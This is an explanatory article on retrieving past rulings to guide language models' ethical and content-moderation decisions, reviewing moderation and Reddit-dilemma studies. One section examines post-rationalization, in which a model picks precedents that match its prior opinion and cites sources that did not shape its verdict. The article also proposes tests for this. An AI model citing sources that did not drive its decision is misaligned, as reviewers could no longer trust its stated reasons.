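# Retrieving past rulings to guide a language model's ethical decisions

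## How a past ruling reaches a model before it decides

Precedent retrieval is a way of guiding the ethical decisions of a language model, a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Before the model judges a new case, a search program finds similar cases that people have already judged and copies them, with their rulings, into the prompt, the text from which the model works. Each copied case serves as a precedent, a reason to decide the new case the same way. Researchers have tried the method on online comments, everyday quarrels, engineering ethics and human rights law. The search technique is fairly new, but courts and moral philosophers had worked out the rules and weak points of reasoning from precedent long before anyone applied it to a language model.

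### One dilemma from start to finish

In an invented case, Mara promised to drive a friend to the airport. An hour before they were to leave, Mara's father fell on the stairs and needed to go to hospital. Mara phoned the friend to cancel and paid for a taxi. Did Mara do wrong?

The system needs a case base, the stored collection of past cases and rulings from which it retrieves precedents. Courts and ethics boards produce one through their ordinary work, but in other settings someone has to build it. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how a team at the University of Washington started one with existing case studies and legal questions from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. Legal experts compared several possible AI replies to each question and named the features that swayed them, such as the user's location or the involvement of vulnerable people. A language model then wrote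 variants of the original cases by changing those features, and members of the public judged whether the variants belonged in the collection and rated an AI's replies to them. A "ruling" can therefore be anything from a court's reasoned judgment to a layperson's rating, and its value as a precedent is limited by the quality of the process that produced it.

Suppose Mara's system holds only three past cases. To search them, the system turns every case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar content have embeddings that lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a plain meaning on its own, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let Mara's case have the embedding (3, 4).

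| Past case | Ruling | Embedding | Similarity to Mara's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport: a driver promised a colleague a lift and cancelled an hour before, to sleep in | Wrong | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Birthday: a guest promised to take the photographs and cancelled an hour before, when their child broke an arm | Not wrong | (0, 5) | 0.80 |
| Drill: a neighbour returned a borrowed drill a month late | Wrong | (5, 0) | 0.60 |

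The last column gives the cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness between embeddings. It treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and the denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. For Mara's case and the airport case, the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each arrow has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the denominator is 25 and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The arrows' lengths don't affect the similarity. For example, doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the similarity is still 0.96.

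The retrieval window, k, is the number of nearest past cases that the system fetches for each new case. With k = 1, the model would see only the airport case, which was ruled "wrong". That case ranks first because it and Mara's are both about a cancelled lift, and the similarity measure doesn't account for the reason for cancelling mattering more than the destination. With k = 2, the model also sees the birthday case, which most people would think is the better guide because an emergency forced that cancellation too. With k = 3, it also sees the drill case, which doesn't help. A wider window makes the system less likely to miss a useful case, but gives the model more irrelevant cases to read.

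In many systems, the model itself then selects among the retrieved cases, which serve as exemplars, or examples in the prompt that the model can follow or ignore. A stricter design makes a selected case a binding precedent, whose ruling enters a fixed procedure that determines the new verdict. Either design might produce the verdict that Mara did nothing wrong, with the birthday case as the citation.

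### Training, fixed examples and written rules

Language models learn from examples in training, but retrieval keeps the examples as text that people can read and edit. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, point out that training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on people's labels already grounds its decisions in cases. They add that problems in how people collected the original data often limit its use as a model of subjective judgment. Training also blends thousands of cases into the model's internal numbers, so it is hard to tell which ones led to a given verdict, and changing the policy requires more training. With retrieval, if a board overturns the birthday ruling, an editor can change one entry, and the next prompt will include the new ruling.

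A fixed set of examples in the prompt is also readable, but every new case gets the same ones, whether or not they fit. Retrieval selects examples for each case. However, if two people describe the same dilemma in different words, their descriptions may have different embeddings, which can lead to different precedents and possibly different verdicts.

The comparison with written rules has drawn the most argument. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers train a model to follow a list of principles. Caputo objects that a principle such as fairness has no content beyond what the model has absorbed from its training data. Anthropic's researchers tested a single general principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, and the resulting model detected harmfulness better than one trained on human preferences. But more specific principles gave better control over the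 behaviour they named, and the general one left the model to interpret "good for humanity" in ways that are hard to foresee. Caputo argues that a set of decided cases gives a value like fairness specific content, much as a lawyer learns what a statute means from how courts have applied it.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, as Caputo partly concedes. Cases leave less room for interpretation, but a model that reads cases about fairness still uses its prior notion of fairness to work out what they have in common. It could read the birthday ruling to mean that emergencies excuse broken promises, or only that duties to one's children do. On the second reading, the ruling doesn't apply to Mara, who was looking after a parent.

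### Casuistry, common law and HYPO

Moral philosophers call reasoning from settled cases casuistry. In *Principles and Particularity* (1994), the bioethicist Arras recalls that American medical ethics turned towards cases after early consultants tried to apply grand theories at the bedside. They could tell a doctor what a follower of Kant or a utilitarian would do, but this was little help to someone who had not chosen between the two theories. Casuistry did not require that choice. The procedure begins with the circumstances of the case (who, what, when, where, how) and the maxims at stake, such as "keep your promises". It then compares the case with a paradigm, a case whose solution nearly everyone accepts. According to Jonsen (1991), in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, the similarities and differences between the two determine the judgment. An unusual case can itself become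 a paradigm in time.

Critics of casuistry have raised objections that apply almost unchanged to retrieval. In *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken*, Strong lists five, including that the method reaches different conclusions from different starting paradigms and that it cannot state the grounds of its conclusions. Strong thinks the objections can be answered. But the one about paradigms still holds for a system that retrieves a single case (k = 1), because the nearest case in the embedding space becomes the paradigm. For Mara, that was the case of the driver who slept in.

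Common law, the tradition of the English and American courts, adds the idea that a past decision can be binding. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the legal philosopher Grant Lamond distinguishes two kinds of authority that a past decision can have. It has theoretical authority if there is good reason to think the earlier court got the law right, which makes the decision evidence about the correct answer. It has practical authority if it partly makes the law, so that later courts must follow it even where they think it mistaken. Individuals seldom treat their own past choices as binding; they reopen the question when they have doubts. An exemplar in a prompt has at most theoretical authority, since the model may ignore it.

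Even a bound court has some freedom to distinguish a past case, which means declining to follow it because it differs from the new one in a way that matters. In Lamond's example, a trustee wrongly gave away trust property, and the court ruled that a recipient who had paid nothing must hand it back. In a later case, the recipient had also paid nothing, but had relied on the gift and pledged it as security for a loan. The later court may let that recipient keep the property only if its ruling retains all the elements of the earlier one, adding only a further restriction, and still supports the result of the earlier case.

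In the 1980s, researchers in AI and law turned these practices into programs. The best known is HYPO, which generated arguments about American trade secret law. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) illustrates it with a real dispute in which Crown Industries, which had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors, accused Kawneer of misappropriating its secrets. HYPO compared cases along "dimensions", legally important features that strengthen or weaken one side's position, such as the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. It first argued for Kawneer by citing *Midland-Ross*, in which a plaintiff who had disclosed secrets lost. It then responded for Crown by distinguishing that case, since the plaintiff there had told 100 outsiders and Crown only a few, and by citing *Data General*, in which the plaintiff won despite 6,000 disclosures. Its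 rebuttal for Kawneer distinguished *Data General* because the recipients in that case, unlike Crown's, had agreed to keep the secret. The court in the real dispute had also relied on *Midland-Ross*.

The same moves work on Mara's case with four factors, which are features that count for or against a ruling. Late notice and a repeated cancellation count against the person who broke the promise, while an emergency and an offer of a substitute count in that person's favour.

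Mara's defender first cites the birthday case, which also involved late notice and an emergency and was ruled "not wrong". The friend might cite the airport case, which also had late notice. The defender then distinguishes that case by pointing out that the driver had no emergency and offered no substitute.

The defender can go further and argue a fortiori, which means that the new case is even stronger than the old one. Mara paid for a taxi, and the birthday guest offered nothing. Lawyers had used such arguments informally for centuries, and Horty (2025) has since worked out a logic of how precedents constrain later courts while leaving them some freedom. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, summarise Horty's test. Write F for the set of factors that favour the old ruling and G for the set that count against it. Departing from the old ruling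 is inconsistent with the precedent whenever

F(old) ⊆ F(new) and G(new) ⊆ G(old),

that is, whenever the new case has at least all the old reasons for the ruling and no new reasons against it. Here F grows from {emergency} to {emergency, substitute}, and G stays at {late notice}. A verdict of "wrong" would contradict the birthday case. Now suppose that Mara had let down the same friend a month earlier. G(new) becomes {late notice, repeated cancellation}, the second condition fails, and the precedent no longer settles the matter. A judge could follow it or distinguish it.

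Cosine similarity cannot explain how two cases are alike or different. It returns one number, which is the same for both sides of a dispute. In *Case-based reasoning and law*, Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006) stress that similarity in law is not static and may depend on one's viewpoint and desired outcome. In line with this view, HYPO looked for the best cases for each party and, as Prakken observes, did not compute a winner. But people had to code its cases by hand, and it had only 33. Later programs applied the same style of analysis to teaching law students and, with SIROCCO, to engineering ethics. Embeddings let a system search many thousands of cases without hand-coding, but they don't provide the explicit factors that hand-coding did. Any comparing and distinguishing now happens inside the language model or in extra steps that designers add.

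### Three claims for the method

Advocates of retrieving precedents hope it will make a model's verdicts better, more consistent, and easier for people to review. These goals are separate, and achieving one is poor evidence of achieving the others.

Researchers mostly judge whether precedents improve a model's decisions by how well those decisions agree with human rulings. To test this, they have to run the same model on the same new cases with and without precedents. They should also try past cases picked at random, because any examples may help a model, if only by showing it what form an answer should take. Even a clear gain shows only that the model agrees more with the people who made the rulings. Those people may disagree with others, or with their own successors. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* (2016), a paper on assessing health technology, lists changes in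 values between past precedents and current cases among the shortcomings of casuistry.

The classic argument for precedent is consistency, meaning that courts should decide similar cases similarly. Caputo expects that grounding an AI's verdicts in cases will likewise make them more predictable. This argument was theoretical. The essay dates from spring 2024, when nobody had yet used the Washington team's approach to train a model, and Caputo has since begun working with that team. A proper test would give the system the same dilemma in several wordings, along with pairs of cases in which the second has even stronger grounds for the same verdict than the first. Consistency also has little to do with correctness, since a court that must follow a wrongly decided precedent is consistently wrong, as is a model that copies a bad ruling every time. A case base that contradicts itself can't provide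 much consistency either, and Rotolo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a case base is consistent.

The claim about review concerns reviewability, which is how well a person can check, contest and correct a decision from the record it leaves. Precedents are appealing here because judges distrust opaque predictions, and Rotolo and colleagues propose to validate an AI's prediction by explaining the decision through past cases. Their system's explanation is a chain of formal steps that leads to the outcome, but a language model's citation doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from the cited case. The model might have cleared Mara without using the birthday case and cited it afterwards. This is a question of citation faithfulness, which is whether a cited source influenced the statement it is attached to. Researchers can investigate it by removing or reversing the precedent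 and checking whether the verdict changes. Finding out whether the citation helps a reviewer requires a separate experiment, in which people review verdicts, some of them mistaken, with and without precedents, and researchers count how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

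## Moderating online comments by past decisions

Content moderation is a natural place to try precedents because moderators decide many cases and record each decision. Two communities may apply the same written rule differently, and their past decisions show the difference. Chen and Zhang circulated a method for using past decisions in 2023 and published their full experiments in 2025. In *Case Law Grounding*, a language model compares a new comment with old ones, but a fixed vote among the old rulings, rather than the model, decides the verdict. This makes the selected cases binding precedents.

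### Three steps to a verdict

First, the system embeds the new comment and retrieves the 15 closest past comments from the same community. Second, the model labels each of the 15 "relevant" or "not relevant" in a separate prompt, which contains the new comment, the past comment and the moderator's ruling on the past comment. Because the prompts are separate, the model can't weigh the past comments against each other. Third, a short program adopts the most common ruling among the relevant comments. If two rulings tie, the program adopts the one whose supporting comment is closest to the new comment.

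In an invented example with k = 5, someone posts in a gaming forum: "Stuck on the last boss? We practise every night on my chat server." The system retrieves these cases:

| Past comment | Similarity | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Giveaway: "Join my chat server for free game keys" | 0.91 | Remove |
| Forty tries: "The last boss took me forty tries, keep practising" | 0.88 | Keep |
| Sidebar: "There's a practice group linked in the sidebar" | 0.84 | Keep |
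| Stream: "I'm streaming the last boss at eight, come and watch" | 0.80 | Remove |
| Question: "Does this game have a chat server?" | 0.77 | Keep |

The verdict depends on which of them the model marks as relevant:

| Marked relevant | Votes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Giveaway, sidebar, stream | 2 remove, 1 keep | Remove |
| Sidebar, stream | 1 remove, 1 keep | Keep, because the sidebar case is closer |
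| None | 0 remove, 0 keep | Remove, because the giveaway case is closest |
| All five | 2 remove, 3 keep | Keep |

The third row follows from Chen and Zhang's rule for an empty selection, which treats all the retrieved cases as tied at zero votes and picks the nearest one by cosine similarity. The forum therefore removes the comment because of the giveaway case, even though the model has just classified that case as irrelevant. A judge without a precedent would instead turn to the statute or to general principles.

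Another approach is to send a post to a human reviewer when no retrieved case is similar enough to it. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that does this. The system counts a retrieved case's vote only if the case's similarity to the new post reaches a threshold set for that case.

Chen and Zhang's vote is also cruder than the legal practice it imitates. Every relevant case counts once, whether it was the nearest match or the fifteenth. When the model distinguishes a past case, that case drops out of the count, and the reasons for distinguishing it have no further effect.

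### Results with a model and with people

Chen and Zhang tried the method on two tasks. The first was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole, three separately run communities on Reddit. The correct answer was whatever the community's moderators had done. (People post in r/AmItheAsshole to ask whether they behaved badly, but the task was only to moderate comments.) The second task was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5 as one of two groups of people would. One group had seen toxic posts but never been targeted by them, and the other had seen them and been targeted. The correct answer was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number.

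Chen and Zhang compared the use of past cases with the use of written rules. The rules were the published community guidelines for the subreddits and, for toxicity, the criteria that the original raters had received. The model, gpt-4-turbo-preview, read the rules and gave its own verdict. They also tested both versions with people, recruiting 35 through Reddit advertisements and 60 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In the case version, these participants marked which past cases applied, as the model had done.

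The table gives the percentage-point gain in accuracy from using cases instead of rules. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two methods were equally accurate.

| Group | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but never targeted | +23.6 (p = 0.004) | +16.7 (p = 0.010) |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | +20.8 (p = 0.006) | +19.1 (p = 0.019) |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.9 (p = 0.011) | +23.3 (p = 0.045) |
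| r/Games | +32.9 (p = 0.006) | +16.0 (p = 0.029) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +10.6 (p = 0.229) | +3.3 (p = 0.721) |

Cases did significantly better in four of the five groups, both for the model and for people. Running five tests raises the chance of getting a low p-value by luck, so researchers usually apply stricter thresholds. Under Holm's correction, a standard method for this, all four of the model's gains would remain significant, but at most one of the people's would.

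People judged only 10 comments from r/Coronavirus, 20 from r/Games and 30 from r/AmItheAsshole, so a single comment could move the accuracy in r/Coronavirus by ten points. Chen and Zhang therefore ran the model on more cases, which people had not judged. Cases worked better than rules in every group, including r/AmItheAsshole, where the gain was 13.3 points (p = 0.0047). This suggests the first test was too small to detect the effect in that subreddit. But the gain in r/Coronavirus fell from 23.9 points to 9.2 (p = 0.042), while the gain in r/Games stayed at 30.0. The method probably helps this model, but by an amount that varies a good deal between communities.

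On the toxicity task, some of the gain may come from calibration. From fifteen of a group's own ratings, a model can learn whether that group would rate a mildly rude post a 2 or a 3, which it can't learn from a list of warning signs. This could improve its predictions even if it learns nothing from the ratings about what toxicity is.

An earlier version of the study, with 156 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, also measured consistency using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than by chance. Among five people moderating the same comments, the median kappa was 0.328 with cases and below zero with rules. The method itself produces some of that improvement, because everyone received the same retrieved cases and a vote can turn different selections into the same verdict.

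No one seems to have repeated the experiment on a 2026 model. Three studies from autumn 2026, including one by Lu and colleagues, test parts of it with newer systems, but none combines the model's selection step with a binding vote.

### How much the selection step contributes

A system could skip the model and take a vote of all the retrieved cases. Chen and Zhang plotted this as a reference line labelled "knn" ("k nearest neighbours"). In the invented example, it is the row in which all five cases vote. Any gap between this line and the full method is due to whoever selected the precedents. However, the published significance tests compare cases with rules, so they don't show how much of the gain over rules a plain vote would have achieved.

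A second reference line, the "oracle", marks the best result that any selection could achieve. It counts a verdict as correct whenever at least one retrieved case has the correct ruling. At small values of k, the oracle was often less than perfectly accurate because every case retrieved for some comments had the wrong ruling. It reached perfect accuracy more consistently as k grew, but this is easy to achieve when the only rulings are "keep" and "remove". If the two rulings were equally common and unrelated to similarity, the chance that all 15 cases would have the wrong ruling is 1 in 2^15, or 1 in 32,768. A perfect oracle at k = 15 is therefore poor evidence that the system has retrieved useful cases.

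Chen and Zhang also estimated accuracy for k = 1, 3, 5 and 10 by taking the selections made at k = 15 and dropping those outside the smaller window, rather than repeating the task for each value. At k = 1 the model has no influence. The only retrieved case determines the result even if the model doesn't mark it as relevant, because the method falls back on that case when the selection is empty. The full method, the plain vote and the oracle must therefore have the same accuracy at k = 1, and that accuracy depends only on the search.

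Beyond that, they found no consistent relation between k and accuracy, and no significant difference between neighbouring values of k. In most groups accuracy levelled off, but at different points. It did so at around three to five cases for r/Coronavirus and the raters who had never been targets, while for r/Games it was still improving at ten. Accuracy was erratic with very small windows, and in some groups it dipped before it rose. In r/AmItheAsshole it rose and then fell, and even the best window did not beat the rules significantly (p = 0.079). Since a designer can't know in advance where accuracy will level off for a community, Chen and Zhang advise against choosing a very small k to save money.

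The plain vote can work well if the case base is large and the search is good. Lu and colleagues use no model to select precedents. Expert moderators sorted their library of 40,000 posts about conflict between men and women into four levels of risk, and each new post is labeled by a vote among up to 16 retrieved cases. Averaged over the four levels, precision (the share of posts given a label that were labeled correctly) was 84.6%, and recall (the share of posts belonging to a level that were given its label) was 83.9%. The number of retrieved cases, k, mattered more clearly than in Chen and Zhang's data. Precision on safe posts rose from 77% at k = 4 to 85% at k = 16, but only to 87% at k = 24.

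Much of this depends on what the system embeds. Lu and colleagues trained a separate model on 100,000 annotated posts to extract a post's topic, its main claim and any phrases that might make it risky, and the system embeds that extract. In a test on 2,000 posts, half safe and half unsafe, precision on the safe ones was 66.0% with the raw text, 73.0% with an ordinary summary and 85.6% with the extract. Searching on raw text has the same weakness that put the wrong case first for Mara. With a better description of the case, the search can do some of the selecting that Chen and Zhang leave to a model.

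Lu and colleagues also warn that a vote depends on the mix of cases in the library. If the library holds many more cases with one label, that label can win because it is common. Many near-identical cases can also outvote the rest, and if they share a mistaken ruling, the vote counts that mistake several times.

### Bound and free decision-makers

In their tests, Chen and Zhang changed both what the model was given and how the verdict was reached. The model gave its own verdict when it had rules, but when it had cases it only chose which past rulings to count in a vote on the verdict. The gain could come from the cases, from no longer having the model give the verdict, or from both.

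The experiment with people tested past cases both as binding precedents and as exemplars. After marking the precedents, each participant also gave a final decision that didn't have to follow them, so the past cases served only as exemplars. In the four groups where the binding vote had beaten the rules, these free decisions, made by the same people with the same cases, did not differ significantly from decisions made with rules (p = 0.635, 0.360, 0.458 and 0.266). r/AmItheAsshole was again the exception, as free decisions there beat the rules by 20.0 points (p = 0.020) and the binding vote did not.

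Outside that subreddit, people seem to have been better at recognising a comparable case than at inferring the community's verdict from it, plausibly because their own opinion of the comment influenced them again at the last step. The evidence is thin, though. Each p-value compares one method with the rules, and none compares bound with free decisions directly. With so few comments, a real benefit could easily fail to reach significance.

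Chen and Zhang never tested the model in this way. They report that they could not fit all the precedents and a final decision into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. An earlier draft used a prompt that listed the cases together, but the prompt's sample answers counted the precedents and named the most common ruling before stating a decision, which left the model little freedom in its own decision. The test would be easy to run with a 2026 model, since 15 comments would take up very little of its context window.

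Lu and colleagues come closest to it. One of their comparison systems, the mid-sized open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read examples retrieved from the same library and then made its own decisions. Its precision and recall averaged about 65%, about 19 points below the vote. Without examples, it averaged about 50%. Examples helped, and a binding vote helped more, which fits the pattern in Chen and Zhang's human results. However, Lu and colleagues had built and tuned their own system for this platform, and a stronger model might have made better use of the examples.

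A binding system using the same library can be adapted quickly to a new policy. When a revision changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts, editors updated the affected cases without retraining anything, and average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. The model with exemplars fell from about 65% to 54%, but its examples still had the old labels, so its drop mainly shows the effect of not updating them.

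Past rulings can strongly affect the decisions of models that are left to decide for themselves. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, asked models to decide on requests for refunds or other payments, giving them a written policy and three past cases. They chose close calls and reversed only the recorded decisions of the past cases. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update had removed a feature that the shop had advertised. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six tries when the past cases were labelled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labelled "approve".

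Under policies written for the study, switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval across the requests by 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These past cases were near-copies of the new request. When DeepSeek was instead given variants of a different request under the same policy, the effect shrank from about 43 points to 9, with a margin of error that reached zero. An ordinary search will often find precedents more like these variants, so the effect may be closer to 9 points than to 43.

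The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, DeepSeek approved 26.2 percentage points fewer requests after reading about requests that deserved approval than after reading about requests that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that a borderline request looks weaker beside clearly good ones. The drop was about as large for requests that human judges would have approved as for those they would have denied, so it didn't just correct mistakes. This effect can outweigh that of the recorded decisions. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of requests when it saw no past cases, but 44.1% after seeing three good requests correctly marked "approve". A binding vote would avoid this error because three votes for approval always produce approval.

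Neither taking a vote nor leaving the model free to decide protects against wrong rulings in the case base. Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the stored decisions, choosing the cases that the search ranked highest, and DeepSeek's new decisions shifted about 40 points toward the errors. Having a model decide each past case afresh before showing it cut the shift to less than ten points. But the checking model also made mistakes, and the check missed its target on the measure the researchers had fixed in advance, which used randomly placed errors.

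### Rules and cases together

Real moderators have both a rulebook and a memory of past decisions, which Chen and Zhang describe as complementary. But they tested rules and precedents only separately, so their experiment can't show what precedents add for a moderator who already has good rules.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) ran the combined test on two "System One" models, Jev and Laya. These models read ordinary language as a chatbot does, but they return a choice from a fixed list, with probabilities, instead of writing text. They read the five most similar past cases and then decided freely. They scored a point for correctly identifying the rule that a comment broke, or that it broke none.

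Adding precedents to the rules raised Jev's accuracy by 12.4 points in six large subreddits, from 52.7% to 65.1%. The gain was 5.2 points in a test across many more subreddits and 22.2 points on a collection of sentences sorted by Facebook's hate-speech policies. Laya started from a much lower level, and its results on the same three tests changed by −1.4, +1.4 and +9.3 points. Precedents can therefore improve on written rules alone even when they aren't binding, but the benefit depends heavily on the model.

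Jev did better still with precedents and no rules, scoring 72.5% in the six subreddits. That figure overstates the method's success, because Jev could choose only among the rules that its retrieved cases had broken, plus "no rule broken", which left fewer wrong answers to pick. In the wider test the same set-up scored 58.3% but named the right rule for only 26.5% of the comments that broke one. Half the comments in that test broke no rule, so a system that approved everything would have scored 50%. When Mazzoni and Failla kept the short list and added the text of the rules, Jev's score in the six subreddits fell to 71.1%, so the wording of the rules seemed to add little once precedents had narrowed the choice.

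They also checked whether Jev was relying only on the names of the Facebook policies attached to the past cases. When they replaced the names with arbitrary codes, Jev did slightly better, scoring 52.5% compared with 50.9% with the names. It must have learned from the examples which kinds of sentence belonged to which code.

Neither Chen and Zhang nor Mazzoni and Failla ran a control with randomly chosen past cases, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on retrieval.

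### A selection prompt that reveals the ruling

The most serious doubt about Chen and Zhang's method is that its second step could allow post-rationalization, which means reaching an answer first and then attaching a source that fits it. In each selection prompt, the model sees how the moderator ruled on the past comment before it decides whether that comment should count. It could therefore form an opinion of the new comment first and mark as relevant the cases whose rulings agree with it. In the invented example, a model that disapproves of advertising could select the giveaway and stream cases, and one that sees a friendly offer of help could select the other three. Either way, the vote would return the model's own opinion.

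Chen and Zhang's definition of a precedent makes this more likely. They describe it as a case that supports a similar decision because its circumstances are substantially similar, and add that such cases fall on the same side of the line between rulings as the new one. Applying the last part requires some idea of how the new case should be decided. The model's prompt is looser and requires only "some similarities", so the model can choose from many cases. A wide window adds to the problem, because the oracle is nearly perfect at k = 15 only thanks to the large number of cases, and with that many a model can nearly always find a precedent for the wrong verdict too.

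The accuracy results are some evidence against the extreme version of this worry, that the model was only passing on its own opinion. If it had been, it might have been expected to do about as well as it did when it decided with the rules, but it did much better. However, the rules could have made its decisions worse, for instance by making it too strict, and Chen and Zhang did not measure how well it judged comments with neither rules nor cases. The results would also fit a model that leaned towards precedents whose rulings it agreed with, while the retrieved cases still corrected many of its mistakes. Hiding the rulings during the selection step would help to settle the matter, and the design would still work because the program needs the rulings only when it counts the votes.

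## Judging everyday conflicts from similar Reddit posts

On r/AmItheAsshole, one of the forums in Chen and Zhang's moderation study, people post about quarrels with partners, relatives, friends and colleagues, and other users judge whether the poster was in the wrong. The posts and verdicts form a large public collection of everyday dilemmas, which two systems use as a case base. One predicts the forum's verdict, and the other predicts an individual user's verdict. Both show past judgments to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as examples rather than binding precedents.

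### How a post gets its verdict

Users normally put one of five labels in their replies. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gives these definitions:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| YTA ("You're the Asshole") | The poster is at fault |
| NTA ("Not the Asshole") | The poster is not to blame, and the other party is |
| ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here") | Both parties are to blame |
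| NAH ("No Assholes Here") | Neither party is to blame |
| INFO ("Not Enough Info") | The post leaves out details that would decide the matter |

If Mara posted the story of the cancelled lift, NAH would mean that nobody did wrong, and NTA would mean that only the friend did.

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, describe how the forum turns these replies into one verdict. After 18 hours, a bot gives the post the label of the reply with the most upvotes, regardless of the labels in the other replies. If 60 of 100 replies to Mara are YTA but the reply with the most upvotes is NTA, the official verdict is NTA, just as it would be if all 100 replies were NTA.

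Some studies don't use the official verdict. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, counted the labels in the replies instead. Researchers also often merge the labels into two groups, with NTA and NAH meaning that the poster behaved acceptably and YTA and ESH meaning that the poster didn't. This simplifies scoring, but the merged label can't show whether the other party was at fault.

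### What a forum verdict is worth as a ruling

Unlike judges, who hear both sides of a dispute, the forum's users read only the poster's account. Munir and colleagues point out that posters often leave out facts that would make them look worse. Some commenters notice the gaps, but their comments may not get the most upvotes.

To see how much the counting method matters, the researchers took 600 highly contested posts and replaced the most popular comment's label with a verdict based on a weighted count of the comments. GPT-5.1 recorded whether each comment described the poster as causing harm, acting intentionally, showing empathy or apologising. It also scored each comment's reasoning, and a well-argued comment could count up to 25 times as much as a poorly argued one. A program then found the description of events that best fitted the weighted comments, and fixed rules turned that description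 into a verdict. The verdict differed from the most popular comment's label in 372 cases (62%), most often changing from NTA to YTA.

The experiment shows that, on contested posts, the same comments can support different verdicts depending on how someone combines them. It doesn't show that the forum was wrong in 62% of those cases, because the fixed rules are strict. Any intentional harm leads to YTA, even if the poster apologised. Human reviewers who hadn't seen the forum's verdicts agreed with the new ones 86% of the time, but they checked only 50 posts.

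The comments aren't independent judgments either, because users can read earlier replies before they write their own. A thousand upvotes are therefore weaker evidence than the separate judgments of a thousand people. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured how much other people's views can affect a judgment. They asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from the forum. Some participants then saw what share of the forum's users had agreed with them, without any arguments, and judged again. They changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group that didn't see this information. Where participants had room to become more confident, they did so in 25.9% of cases, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

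Men seem to receive more blame than women on the forum mainly because they post about different situations. Across 33,421 posts, Betti and colleagues found that men's odds of being blamed were 2.21 times women's, but most of the difference disappeared when they paired posts by men and women about similar situations. Some gender bias may remain in posts about friendships and relationships.

A forum verdict is thus a record of which opinion was most popular on one person's account of a quarrel.

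### Refining a verdict one post at a time

Boraske and Burns (2025), in *Context is Key*, built a system to match the Reddit forum's judgments. They collected about 50,000 conflicts and stored their embeddings. For each new conflict, the system retrieves the most relevant posts and gives them to GPT-4o one at a time so the model gradually refines its judgment.

With the three past cases from Mara's example, GPT-4o might first read about the driver who cancelled a lift to sleep in, and lean towards "wrong". It might then read about the guest whose child broke an arm, and switch to "not wrong". The case about the borrowed drill would come last and ideally leave the verdict unchanged. Reading the cases in turn lets the model compare each one closely with the new conflict. But the final verdict could depend on the order if the model sticks to its first answer or gives too much weight to the last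 case. Chen and Zhang's separate prompts largely avoid this problem. Researchers could test for it when cases are read in turn by reversing the order and counting how many verdicts change.

The system reached 83% accuracy and a Matthews correlation of 0.469, a measure that accounts for how common each verdict is. Boraske and Burns report that it outperformed GPT-4o prompted directly, but their abstract doesn't give the direct-prompting score, so we can't tell from the 83% how much the retrieved posts contributed.

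They also report that the rate of toxic responses fell from 22.53% to almost zero. This is useful for anyone deploying such a system, since the forum's vocabulary is abusive, but it is weak evidence about moral judgment because a model can politely give the wrong verdict. The abstract doesn't specify which responses the 22.53% describes, so it is unclear whether the precedents caused the improvement.

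### Why 83% accuracy can mean little

Accuracy is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. In Betti and colleagues' collection, only 22% of posters were blamed, so a program that cleared everyone would have been 78% accurate.

The Matthews correlation corrects for this by using all four possible outcomes. Let TP be the number of at-fault posters whom the system blames and FN the number whom it wrongly clears. Let TN be the number of posters not at fault whom it clears and FP the number whom it wrongly blames. Then

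MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A score of 1 means that every verdict is correct, 0 means that the system's verdicts are unrelated to the correct ones, and −1 means that every verdict is the wrong way round. Here are two invented systems judging 1,000 posts, of which 220 have an at-fault poster:

| | Clears everyone | Finds half of those at fault |
|---|---|---|
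| At fault, blamed (TP) | 0 | 110 |
| At fault, cleared (FN) | 220 | 110 |
| Not at fault, blamed (FP) | 0 | 60 |
| Not at fault, cleared (TN) | 780 | 720 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 83% |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.47 |

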